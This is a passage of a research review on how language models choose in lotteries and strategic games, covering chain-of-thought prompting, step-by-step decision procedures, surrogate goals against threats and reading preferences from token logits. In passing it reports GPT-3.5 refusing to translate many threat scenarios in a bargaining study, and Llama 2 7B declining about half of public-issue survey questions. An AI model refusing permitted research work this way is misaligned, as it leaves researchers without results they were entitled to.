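The best evidence that reasoning is associated with steadier choices comes from the lottery study by Ge and colleagues. They tested 20 models: seven commercial or frontier systems, seven open-weight models and six checkpoints from partway through the training of the Olmo 3 family. They also gave the same choices to 360 people in the United States. The task had no other player, so it didn't require guessing what someone else would do.

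The questions came from three pairs of lotteries:

| Option A | Average of A | Option B | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair had one version with gains and another with losses. Sometimes the prompt stated the probabilities, and sometimes it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs and left the model to infer them. Ge and colleagues asked every question in both orders and under three conditions: the letter only, the letter with one brief sentence of explanation, and the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. This came to 324 questions per model, and they asked each one ten times. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary player who always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

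GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues call reasoning models, chose much like the imaginary maximiser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. The open-weight models showed the same difference between reasoning and conversational models.

All the frontier models were fairly decisive, and the reasoning models more so. The reasoning and conversational models differed much more in consistency. Reordering the options, or describing the same amounts as losses instead of gains, strongly affected the conversational models but made almost no difference to the reasoning models. People were much less decisive than the models, but this comparison is a little unfair because the figure for people pools hundreds of participants, so disagreement between individuals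 looks like indecision.

The lists of past payoffs offer some support for the computational argument. To use them well, a model has to average up to 100 numbers, which is much more work than reading a stated probability. When the frontier conversational models had to do this, their choices moved sharply away from the maximiser's, while those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little. But most of the open-weight reasoning models also showed large shifts, so training a model to reason doesn't solve the problem by itself.

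#### Short explanations did better than mathematical ones

Most models, including nearly all the conversational ones, made choices closer to the maximiser's when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved their choices back again, even though the task was about expected payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, as both kinds of explanation moved its choices further from the maximiser's. The instruction hardly affected the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two of the smaller reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like most of the conversational models, and two larger open-weight reasoning models changed their choices only when the prompt asked for mathematics.

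Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models, which lack training in mathematical reasoning, respond to the request by writing more without reasoning better. This is plausible, but it is also unclear whether the models explained their choices before or after making them. Ge and colleagues asked for "'A' or 'B' plus" an explanation without saying which should come first, and they acknowledge that they did not separate the two orders. A model that follows the wording literally will give the letter first, so its explanation will come too late to affect the choice. The improvement would then have to come from the request itself, as in the experiments by Sin and colleagues. The result shows that asking for a short explanation changes what models choose, but it can't show that writing a short argument before choosing leads to a better choice.

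The comparison between the two groups has a similar limit, because reasoning models differ from conversational ones in their training as well as in whether they reason before replying. Ge and colleagues compared related versions of the same open-weight models and concluded that training for mathematical reasoning was the main difference. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt for GPT-4.1 makes it write more, but probably won't make its choices as stable as GPT-5.1's.

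### Evidence from games

The broadest test of step-by-step prompting in games is by Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*. They tested 22 models on 13 games, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a competitive game with three actions per player, and repeated each game 30 times at a temperature of 1. In the basic prompt, they asked only for the number of a row or column and told the model to leave out its thinking. For 13 of the models, they also published results from a chain-of-thought prompt, in which they told the model to analyse the possible outcomes, explain its reasoning step by step and finish with the number.

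They did not score answers as right or wrong. Instead they estimated how many steps of "what will the other player do?" would best explain the choices. The calculation starts with an imaginary level-0 player who picks at random. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and leans towards the best reply, a level-2 player expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. A player at level k chooses an action with average payoff U according to:

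P(action) = exp(γkU) / Σ exp(γkU)

The sum runs over all available actions. This is the softmax formula again, with γk in place of 1/T, so higher levels respond more sharply to payoffs. The score τ is the average level that best fits the 30 answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting did not generally improve the published scores, raising 81 and lowering 85. Qwen's QwQ-32B improved in nine of the 13 games and Llama-3.1-405B in three. Jia and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps models whose reasoning is weak, and the scores follow that pattern. Scores that were below 1 without reasoning rose in 49 of 65 cases, compared with 32 of 101 for scores of 1 or higher.

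Chance could produce much the same pattern. A score that is low partly because of bad luck in 30 answers will tend to rise on the next measurement whatever the prompt, and a lucky high score will tend to fall. Separating the two explanations would require running the basic prompt twice to see how much the scores change by chance.

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, the later conference version of the study, Jia, Yuan and colleagues examine the models' reasoning and offer a different account. They compare the largest gain and the largest drop in the basic competitive game. Claude 3 Opus, whose score rose from 1.13 to 4.26, looked for the row with the best worst case, misread some of the payoffs, then noticed and corrected the mistake. GPT-4o, whose score fell from 1.54 to 0.51, assumed that its opponent wanted to minimise GPT-4o's payoff and settled a tie by comparing averages. On this account,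 reasoning helps a model that starts with a suitable approach, because it has a chance to catch its errors, but a model that starts with a wrong assumption only builds on it.

The first half of this is convincing and is probably the study's best argument for reasoned answers. If Claude had answered immediately, its misreading would have gone unnoticed and uncorrected. The contrast with GPT-4o is less clear. Claude found two rows with a worst case of −5 and chose the one with the higher maximum. In the same game, the column player also has two options with a worst case of −5, and GPT-4o chose the one with the higher average. The two models seem to have reasoned in nearly the same way, since both looked for the best worst case, as a player would against an opponent who wants to minimise their payoff.

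The score also has problems. In the basic Stag Hunt, Stag earns 8 or 0 and Hare earns 7 or 5. Against a random opponent, Stag averages 4 and Hare 6, so every level above 0 favours Hare, and the formula never predicts Stag more than half the time. A model that always chose Stag, perhaps because it expected the other player to do the same, would therefore look as if it were guessing. Its γ would be estimated at zero, which makes every level behave identically, so τ could be any number. Jia and colleagues report a γ of 0.000 for more than a third of their combinations of model and game under the basic prompt, including Claude 3 Opus in the competitive game. That model's starting score of 1.13, from which it made its large gain, may therefore mean very little.

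They also report that models did not score higher when they reasoned longer. Of the three models they examined closely, GPT-o1 scored highest in the basic competitive game and used the fewest tokens there, about 7,700 on average. DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest and used about 11,000, many of them to question its own conclusions. In the basic Stag Hunt, R1 shared the top score and used only about 1,800. With only three models, it is hard to tell whether longer reasoning lowers scores or models write more when they are stuck.

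Each of the three models tended to reason the same way from game to game. GPT-o1 looked for the option with the best worst case, even in games where both players gain from trust. GPT-o3-mini usually tried to predict the other player's move, and R1 assumed that the other player would pursue their own payoff. A model that reasons the same way in every game can give steady, easy-to-follow answers that suit only some of the games.

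## The case for splitting the decision into steps

A model that reasons freely also decides what to reason about, and it may leave out the question on which the game depends. GPT-o1's habit of looking for the best worst case, for example, gives no weight to what the other player is likely to do. Some researchers therefore prescribe the questions and have the model answer each of them before it names an action:

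1. What can each player do?
2. What does each outcome pay?
3. What will the other player do?
4. Given that, which action is best?

The case for this method is partly that the answers should improve, and partly that researchers can see where a bad answer went wrong.

### One decision, worked through

Take a Battle of the Sexes in which a player earns 10 for meeting at her own favourite place, 7 for meeting at the other player's favourite and 0 if they miss each other. The rules answer the first two questions. For the third, she needs a probability p that the other player will go to her favourite. Going there herself then earns 10p on average, and going to the other place earns 7(1 − p). Her own favourite is better when:

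10p > 7(1 − p), which means p > 7/17 ≈ 0.41

If she thinks the other player is flipping a coin, she should go to her own favourite, for an average of 5 instead of 3.5. If she puts p at 0.3, she should go to the other player's favourite, for an average of 4.9 instead of 3.

A model can go wrong in at least three places:

| Failure | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payoff | It swaps the 10 and the 7 | The threshold moves to 0.59, so it gives way too readily |
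| Wrong belief | It puts p at 0.8 when the other player is certain to go elsewhere | It goes to its own favourite and earns 0 |
| Action ignores belief | It puts p at 0.1 and goes to its own favourite anyway | It expects 1 when it could expect 6.3 |

A model can give the same answer because its belief about the other player is wrong or because it doesn't use that belief when choosing. Better information about the other player would help only in the first case.

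### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

Akata and colleagues found a clear case of a model ignoring its own belief. They had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, all long since surpassed, play 1,224 ten-round, two-by-two games against each other. In every round, the prompt contained the rules and the results so far. GPT-4 earned 85% of its highest possible score. It did best in games where one outcome suited both players (99%) and worse in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes (80%).

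GPT-4 played inflexibly, which helped it in some games and hurt it in others. In one ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player got 8 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 10 for defecting alone. GPT-4's programmed partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, scoring 90 points. Cooperating in every round would have scored 72.

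In Battle of the Sexes, with the 10, 7 and 0 payoffs above, the programmed partner alternated between the two places, as people often do in this game, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so the two met in only half the rounds. Changing the order and labels of the options, the currency or the cover story made no difference.

To find out whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move. GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when the prompt presented it as an observer of someone else's game. However, its own choices didn't follow from these predictions.

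They then tried a "social chain-of-thought" prompt, which had GPT-4 predict the other player's move and think through the possible outcomes before choosing. With this prompt, it began to alternate in round 5, the same round in which its predictions had become reliable. The payoffs show how much each failure cost:

| Play against the alternating partner | Rounds in which they met | Points |
|---|---|---|
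| GPT-4, choosing immediately | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-4, predicting first | 8 | 71 |
| A player who follows the pattern from the start | 10 | 85 |

Acting on its predictions gained GPT-4 21 points. It lost the remaining 14 in rounds 2 and 4, before it had recognised the pattern.

Asking for a prediction also helped GPT-4 coordinate with other models. The share of rounds in which both players chose the same option rose from 50% to 80% with Claude 2 and from 40% to 80% with text-davinci-003. With Llama 2 it was 100% under either prompt, but this is weak evidence of coordination because Llama 2 always chose option J, the first one listed, whether or not J was its favourite.

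The results depended on which side GPT-4 played. The figures above are for GPT-4 as player 1. When it was player 2 and faced the alternating partner, the prediction prompt lowered the share of rounds in which they met from 50% to 30%. The main text of the article doesn't explain this drop. GPT-4 may have begun to alternate out of step with its partner. Two copies of the programmed partner, each opening with the other's favourite, never met in ten rounds.

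Finally, 195 people played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, some against the plain version and some against the version that predicted first. In Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher against the predicting version, with an estimated effect of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the two players chose the same option more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores showed no clear change (0.10, from −0.31 to 0.51). People's gain may come partly from GPT-4 giving way more often. Against an unprompted copy of itself, the predicting version chose its own favourite in only one round out of ten.

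The experiments give good reason to ask for a prediction instead of an immediate answer. They are weaker evidence that prescribed steps work better than free-form reasoning, because Akata and colleagues did not report a condition in which GPT-4 reasoned without being told to predict.

### Search, values and beliefs

An earlier study, *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023), did include that comparison. It used a program to turn simple games into worked examples for the prompt. Each example had up to three parts: going through the possible combinations of actions (*search*), working out what each was worth to a player with a given goal (*value assignment*), and inferring hidden information from the other player's actions (*belief tracking*).

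One example gave the two players, Gopher and Bob, payoffs that fell steadily from 8 to 1. The first step was to average Bob's payoffs for each of his actions (5 and 3) and predict that he would choose the first. The second was to compare what Gopher would earn in reply (8 or 4) and choose the action worth 8. After two such examples, the model had to solve new games by itself.

The main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on code, run at a temperature of 0. The test games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes, each with five sets of payoffs. An answer counted as correct if it was the best reply to the opponent described in the prompt.

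| Prompt | Correct in one-stage games, out of 35 | Correct in two-stage games, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no examples | 10 | 9 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 17 | 11 |
| Immediate answer, two examples | 13 | 8 |
| Two examples with search and values | 35 | 27 |
| The same without search | 23 | 15 |
| The same without values | 31 | 14 |

In the one-stage games, both players moved at once. Prescribed steps did far better than free-form reasoning, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the free-form prompt had no worked examples. The last two rows are more informative because their prompts kept the examples and left out only part of the reasoning. Without the values, the model gave four fewer correct answers in the one-stage games and 13 fewer in the two-stage games, where it had more outcomes to keep track of.

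The belief steps helped when the opponent could lie about its next move. The model chose the best reply in all 50 of these games with the belief steps and in 33 without them. Results were also better with the belief steps in tests with other hidden information, but those tests used only five games each.

The steps did not help every model. The small text-curie-001 got 27 of the 35 one-stage games right both with and without them. Without the steps, code-davinci-002 got 13 right, so the small model's higher score probably came from some tendency that happened to match the right answers.

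Gandhi and colleagues let the model write its reasoning freely, but once it reached the phrase that introduced its action, the software allowed only actions that existed in the game. This guaranteed a usable answer every time, but the action might not follow from the reasoning, since a model whose argument had broken down would still have to name a valid action.

### Steps in separate conversations

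The steps can also take place in separate conversations, so that the model makes its final choice without seeing the earlier work. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study threats.

Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 of its own money as about stopping the adverts. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way, and Bob isn't harmed if it carries out the threat. Preventing the burning is a *surrogate goal*, which the agent has only to draw threats away from what Bob really cares about. This works only if the agent gives in to both kinds of threat equally often.

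The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with GPT-4's help, and gave each one an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. They sampled 20 replies per scenario. The model had to end each reply with a line starting "Answer=" so software could record whether it gave in. One version of the prompt asked for brief reasoning before that line, and another told the model to give none.

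The prompt also advised models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to give in to ineffective ones, with examples of each. Oesterheld and colleagues added this advice because, in early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made equal treatment trivial, and models often gave in to pointless threats. How often a model gave in therefore reflects the advice as well as its own tendencies. The comparison between the two kinds of threat is more informative, because the advice was the same for both.

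They compared a single prompt explaining the surrogate goal, fine-tuning (further training on example responses), and a procedure with three steps:

1. **Detect.** The model answers fixed questions about the scenario, such as whether someone is making a coercive threat and whether the money belongs to the threatener.
2. **Translate.** If the threat is to burn money, the model rewrites it in a new conversation as an ordinary threat of equal cost.
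3. **Respond.** In another new conversation, the model sees only the rewritten scenario and decides whether to give in.

They also tried this procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation. In every version, the last conversation doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't dismiss the threat on the grounds that burning money hurts nobody. If detection and translation work perfectly, the model will treat both kinds of threat alike, because it will answer the same question for each.

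To measure success, Oesterheld and colleagues squared the difference between the two rates of giving in and averaged the result over the scenarios. Sampling noise makes this figure too high. With 20 replies to each threat, a model that had a 50% chance of giving in to each would show an average squared difference of 0.025, as if the rates differed by about 16 percentage points. The team therefore subtracted an estimate of the noise.

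Fine-tuning brought the responses closest together. The three-step procedure was a close second and the single prompt was much worse. But the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The single prompt changed it by a little over 5 points with reasoning and by more than 10 without. The researchers favour the three-step procedure overall, although it failed on GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

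These steps control which question reaches the model, but the model still decides whether to give in as a single step, with or without free-form reasoning. Oesterheld and colleagues argue convincingly that separate conversations are safer than going through the same steps in one long chain of thought, but they did not report a test comparing the two. They also used fairly old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones may follow the single prompt better.

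### Do the steps supply the strategy?

A researcher who tells a model how to decide may end up measuring the effect of the instructions. This can easily happen with the worked examples from Gandhi and colleagues, who assume a naive opponent that treats the other player's move as random and picks the action with the highest average payoff. In the Battle of the Sexes above, the opponent averages 5 from its own favourite and 3.5 from the other place, so it goes to its favourite, and the right reply is always to give way. In the Stag Hunt that pays 4, 3 and 0, the opponent averages 2 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so the right reply is Hare.

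A model that follows these steps will look accommodating in one game and cautious in the other, whatever it would have done without them. If two such models played Battle of the Sexes against each other, each would go to the other's favourite and both would earn nothing. The score of 35 out of 35 shows that code-davinci-002 could carry out the procedure, but it isn't evidence of how the model tends to play.

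The same steps can lead to very different actions, though. With the same examples but a new goal in the instructions, code-davinci-002 chose correctly in all 35 games when it had to help its opponent, and in all 35 when both players wanted the highest total payoff. It chose correctly in 33 of 35 with an invented goal called "daxity", the player's own payoff minus the opponent's. The goal and the description of the opponent determine the action, so a researcher who wants to learn about a model's tendencies should leave both open. For example, "What do you expect the other player to do?" gives away much less of the answer than "The other player picks the action with the highest average payoff."

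Researchers can check each step separately, which is the stronger reply to the objection. They can compare the payoffs the model writes down with the rules, its prediction with what the other player does, and its action with the best reply to its own prediction. They can also supply the prediction themselves. In the example above, a model that wants the most points should change its action when p goes from 0.3 to 0.5. If it doesn't, the error is in the last step, choosing the action.

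A random action will sometimes match a model's stated belief, so the rate of agreement has to be compared with chance. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports the chance rate for several games with hidden information, including 50% for a simple form of poker and 12% for Liar's Dice. In the situations where the models' actions depended on the state of the game, Qwen's actions agreed with its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance and Mistral's 17 points more often, while OLMo's agreed slightly less often than chance. The models stated their beliefs after acting, in a separate request that didn't include the action, so they couldn't adjust the belief to justify what they had done. But the belief question described an opponent that nobody could exploit and the action question described no opponent, so some of the mismatches may come from the difference in wording.

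Researchers should also report the payoff lost to mismatches, not just the number of mismatches, because some reduce the payoff much more than others. In Battle of the Sexes, going to the wrong place reduces the payoff by an average of 0.65 points at p = 0.45 and 8.3 points at p = 0.9.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* measures that loss. Its models played repeated two-by-two games against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability, which the models had to work out from past rounds. When Llama 3.1 70B chose immediately, it closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible payoff. The researchers then estimated the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal activity with a linear formula. Playing the best reply to that estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The model therefore had nearly all the information it needed but used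 it poorly, much as GPT-4 had with the alternating partner.

Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' actions considerably and weakened their preference for the letter A, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs. This suggests that getting one intermediate answer right isn't enough. But the models still had to compare the payoffs without writing anything down, so the result doesn't show whether a full set of steps would have worked.

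Newer models have less of this problem. In only 8.5% of games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini could have earned more by following its own stated belief, but the figure rose to 28.1% in games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, showed little of the preference for particular letters. Claude often estimated what the opponent would do as part of its reasoning, without being told to.

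## The case for reading the choice from token probabilities

One view is that a researcher can find out what a model prefers without asking for reasons or splitting the decision into steps, both of which add text before the choice. On this view, the immediate answer already contains a preference, which is the difference between the logits of the permitted answers. Repeated replies look random because the software picks each token by chance. A researcher with access to the logits can measure the difference directly instead of sampling replies.

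### From a logit gap to a choice rate

Suppose a model has to answer J or F. The softmax has the same denominator for both letters, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

P(J) / P(F) = exp(d / T), where d = u(J) − u(F)

If the two letters share nearly all the probability, this rearranges to the earlier formula, P(J) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)), so how often the model chooses J depends only on the gap d divided by the temperature T. With a gap of 0.4, the model chooses J about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, close to a coin flip, and about 83% of the time at 0.25.

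The formula can also be rearranged to estimate the gap from sampled replies, as d = T × ln(P(J) / P(F)). If 24 of 40 replies at a temperature of 1 are J, the best estimate of the gap is 0.41, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 1.04, so 40 replies aren't enough to tell even which letter the model favours. With 400 replies and the same share of J, the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 0.6. Reading the logits gives the gap for that prompt from a single pass.

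### Separating preference from position

A gap in favour of one action may come partly from its place in the list. Suppose that the gap in favour of Stag is 1.0 when Stag comes first and −0.2 when it comes second. If each gap combines a preference for Stag with a bonus for whichever action comes first, then:

preference + position effect = 1.0

preference − position effect = −0.2

Half the sum of the two gaps gives a preference for Stag of 0.4, and half their difference gives a position effect of 0.6. At a temperature of 1, this model chooses Stag 73% of the time in one order and 45% in the other. At a temperature of 0, the stronger position effect makes it always take the first option, so its choices don't reveal the mild preference for Stag that can be read from the logits.

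The calculation assumes that the bonus for coming first is the same in both orders. The 0.6 includes any label bias unless the researcher also swaps the labels.

### Logits as utilities

Economists have a similar problem with people, who don't always make the same choice twice. In a random utility model, a person picks the option with the highest total of a fixed utility and a random shock. Buchanan and Foster show that a language model's choice of token has exactly this form:

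Uᵢ = uᵢ + Tεᵢ

The logit uᵢ serves as the utility, and εᵢ is a shock from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The proof fixes the shock to token i, calculates the probability that every other token has a lower total of utility and shock, and then averages over all the values the fixed shock could take. The resulting probability of choosing token i is 1 / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ) / T), which is another way of writing the softmax.

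Economists studying people have to infer the utilities from choices and assume a distribution for the shocks, but with an open-weight model they can read the logits, and they know the shocks' distribution because the sampling software determines it. This is an advantage, but the equivalence doesn't show that the logits reflect a preference about anything, because it holds for any set of logits, including those of a model that always favours the letter A. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the logits behave as utilities should.

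### Six tests of coherent choice

Each option in their experiment was a portfolio with an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10% and 55%. They described two portfolios in each prompt, asked for only A or B, and ended the prompt with "I choose Option". They tested seven open-weight and five closed models, none of which reasoned before answering. They also repeated each pair with the portfolios swapped, and in most tests they used the half-sum above to remove the position effect.

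| Test | What a coherent chooser does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Puts all the probability on the permitted letters | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 (three models, including Gemma 4) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
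| Transitivity | Favours X over Z if it favours X over Y and Y over Z | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 (Gemma 4) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The models did well on tests of the portfolios' contents but badly on tests of how the prompt presented them. Failing reflexivity does no harm in itself, because the two portfolios are identical, but it shows that the position effect isn't constant. Qwen3 14B's reflexivity score of 0.001 implies an average gap of more than 7 between identical portfolios, while its average position effect on ordinary pairs was about 1.4. Researchers can't measure the effect once and subtract it everywhere, so they have to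 swap the options in every question.

The failures on irrelevant alternatives are more serious. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that adding a portfolio nobody should want changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. A model's ranking of its options is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

Buchanan and Foster measured how often position decided the outcome by counting how often the open-weight models picked the same slot in both orders. This happened in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, in 14% of those where one offered a higher return for more risk, and in 42% of those where the two were about equally attractive to the model. The average gap between the two portfolios, after correcting for position, was 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 respectively. This is expected, since a position effect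 of 0.6 can reverse a preference of 0.4 but not one of 6.

### Estimating how much risk a model accepts

Buchanan and Foster then fitted the gaps with a simple utility function:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. κ converts differences in V into differences in logits. All 12 models had a positive β, so all were risk-averse. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

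For example, suppose a model must choose between a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 40%. The risky portfolio's return is higher by 7, and the quantity in brackets is higher by 1,619, so the gap in its favour is κ(7 − 1,619β). At a temperature of 1, the estimates for Qwen3 14B (κ = 0.632, β = 0.0033) give a gap of about 1.0, so the model should choose the risky portfolio 74% of the time. The estimates for Ministral (κ = 0.098, β = 0.0114) give a gap of about −1.1, so it should choose the risky portfolio 25% of the time.

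Buchanan and Foster also tested the method on models whose risk aversion they had set. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the utility function, one with a β of 0.0001 and the other with a β of 0.0045. On new pairs of portfolios, the method estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456, which is good evidence that it recovers a preference when the model has one.

It is less certain that an ordinary model has a single preference to find. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated β of 0.0091 under the standard prompt, 0.0058 under a reworded one and 0.0002 under one that gave the same figures in a compact format. This change from wording alone is far larger than the fourfold difference between the most and least cautious of the 12 models. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three prompts. A risk attitude measured under one wording may therefore describe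 Gemma 4 reasonably well, but not Llama 3.1 8B.

Asking for reasons didn't remove the position effect either. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect grew in all of them and changed direction in Qwen3 8B. κ rose too, so part of the growth could come from larger logits overall, but the ratio of the position effect to κ also grew, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2.

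### Applying the method to a game

The portfolio task had no other player. In a strategic game, a gap depends on what the model wants and also on what it expects the other player to do. Take the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. If the model cares only about its own average payoff and expects the other player to choose Stag with probability p, the gap in favour of Stag is:

d = κ(4p − 3)

A gap of 0.4 fits p = 0.85 with κ = 1, or p = 0.80 with κ = 2, so the researcher can't tell from one gap how optimistic the model is. Changing the payoff from Hare and measuring the gap again separates the two numbers. If the logit gap falls from 0.4 to −0.6 when the model's own payoff from Hare rises from 3 to 4, one extra point has lowered the gap by 1, so κ is 1. The gap would be zero at a payoff of 3.4, so 4p is 3.4 and p is 0.85. This works only if the change doesn't affect what the model expects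 the other player to do, so the other player's payoffs should stay the same.

### When the logits are hidden

For most of their tests on closed models, Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the choice rates by asking repeatedly. To estimate risk aversion, they used 400 pairs of portfolios in both orders and asked for each choice 20 times, which comes to 16,000 replies per model. They then looked for the numbers that made the observed choices most likely under this formula:

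P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR)))

Δμ is the difference in expected return between A and B, ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ², and α accounts for the average advantage of the option called A. Risk aversion is β = −γ₂ / γ₁. Changing the temperature multiplies γ₁ and γ₂ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so β can be estimated without knowing the temperature.

How strong a model's preference appears depends on the sampling temperature. From choices alone, a model with large logits at a high temperature looks the same as one with small logits at a low temperature. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about games, where researchers often estimate how sharply a player responds to payoffs. These estimates mix the model's own tendencies with the provider's sampling settings, and separating the two would require the token logits.

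Unanimous replies also reveal little about the size of the gap. If all 20 replies are A, the gap is probably above 1.8, but it could be 2 or 10. Replies are most informative when the model is close to indifferent, so it makes sense to start with a wide range of payoffs and then run most of the remaining queries near the point where the choice switches.

Some providers reveal only some of the token probabilities. Google's interface gave Buchanan and Foster the probabilities of the first token, so many of their tests on Gemini needed only one query per question. They write that OpenAI's interface exposes no probabilities, but Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey Response Generation* that it returned the 20 most likely tokens. Checking what a model's interface offers may avoid the need to pay for thousands of samples.

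### When the first token isn't the answer

The main objection to this approach is that the model's first token may not be its answer. Models tuned for conversation often begin with a word such as "Sure" or "I". The answers J and F might then have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 as the first token. These probabilities show which answer the model would favor in the unlikely event that it opened with a letter, but it may go on to write a different answer.

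Mismatches between first-token probabilities and written answers were a serious problem for the models of 2024. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six models 414 questions about public issues, each in ten different orders. They compared the answer in the full text with the answer letter that had the highest first-token probability. The two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. This was partly because of refusals. The 7B model declined to answer about half of the questions, but one letter still had the highest first-token probability.

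The two readouts also disagreed on a general-knowledge test, in 51.4% of cases for the 7B model and 13.2% for the 70B model. Wang and colleagues measured the 7B model's accuracy as 41.0% from its text and 34.9% from its first token. The first token was also easy to influence. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the 70B model's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter.

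For five of the six models, the text answers were also steadier when the options changed order. Some of this steadiness may come from refusals, because a model that declines every time is perfectly consistent. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on factual questions, found that the advantage of text depended on how often the first token and the text disagreed. For Gemma 7B, with a mismatch rate of 56.8%, the entropy under reordering (a measure of how much the answers varied) was 0.87 for the first token and 0.56 for the text. For Mistral 7B, with a mismatch rate of 10.2%, both figures were 0.52. This suggests that the first token is a poor guide mainly for models that don't begin with their answer.

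### What prefilling repaired

A researcher can make the model begin with its answer by writing the opening words of its reply, which the model then continues. This technique is called prefilling. Anthropic's reference page *Create a Message* gives the example "The best answer is (", after which the natural next token is a letter.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The aim was to fix two faults: the most likely first token may not be a permitted letter, or it may be a letter that isn't meant as an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". Each answer began with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table shows results for four of the models on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The accuracy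 figures are based on comparing only the four answer letters, even when another token was more likely.

| Model | Top token was a permitted letter: before | After prefilling | Accuracy: before | After prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

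With prefilling, Llama nearly always opened with a letter, but Phi-4 still opened with something else more than half the time. Without prefilling, Llama was about to write something other than a letter in nine cases out of ten, yet the most likely of the four letters was still correct 63% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The letters' relative probabilities therefore held most of the information about the answer even when the model was not about to write a letter. This supports reading the choice from probabilities, but it isn't true of every model, since Gemma 2 9B scored only 33.9% without prefilling and 72.1% with it.

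Telling the models in the prompt to answer only with one of the options was less reliable than prefilling. For example, it lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy on the same test to 58.1%. Prefilling also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. Llama's calibration error on MMLU, which measures the mismatch between the two, fell from 0.206 to 0.129.

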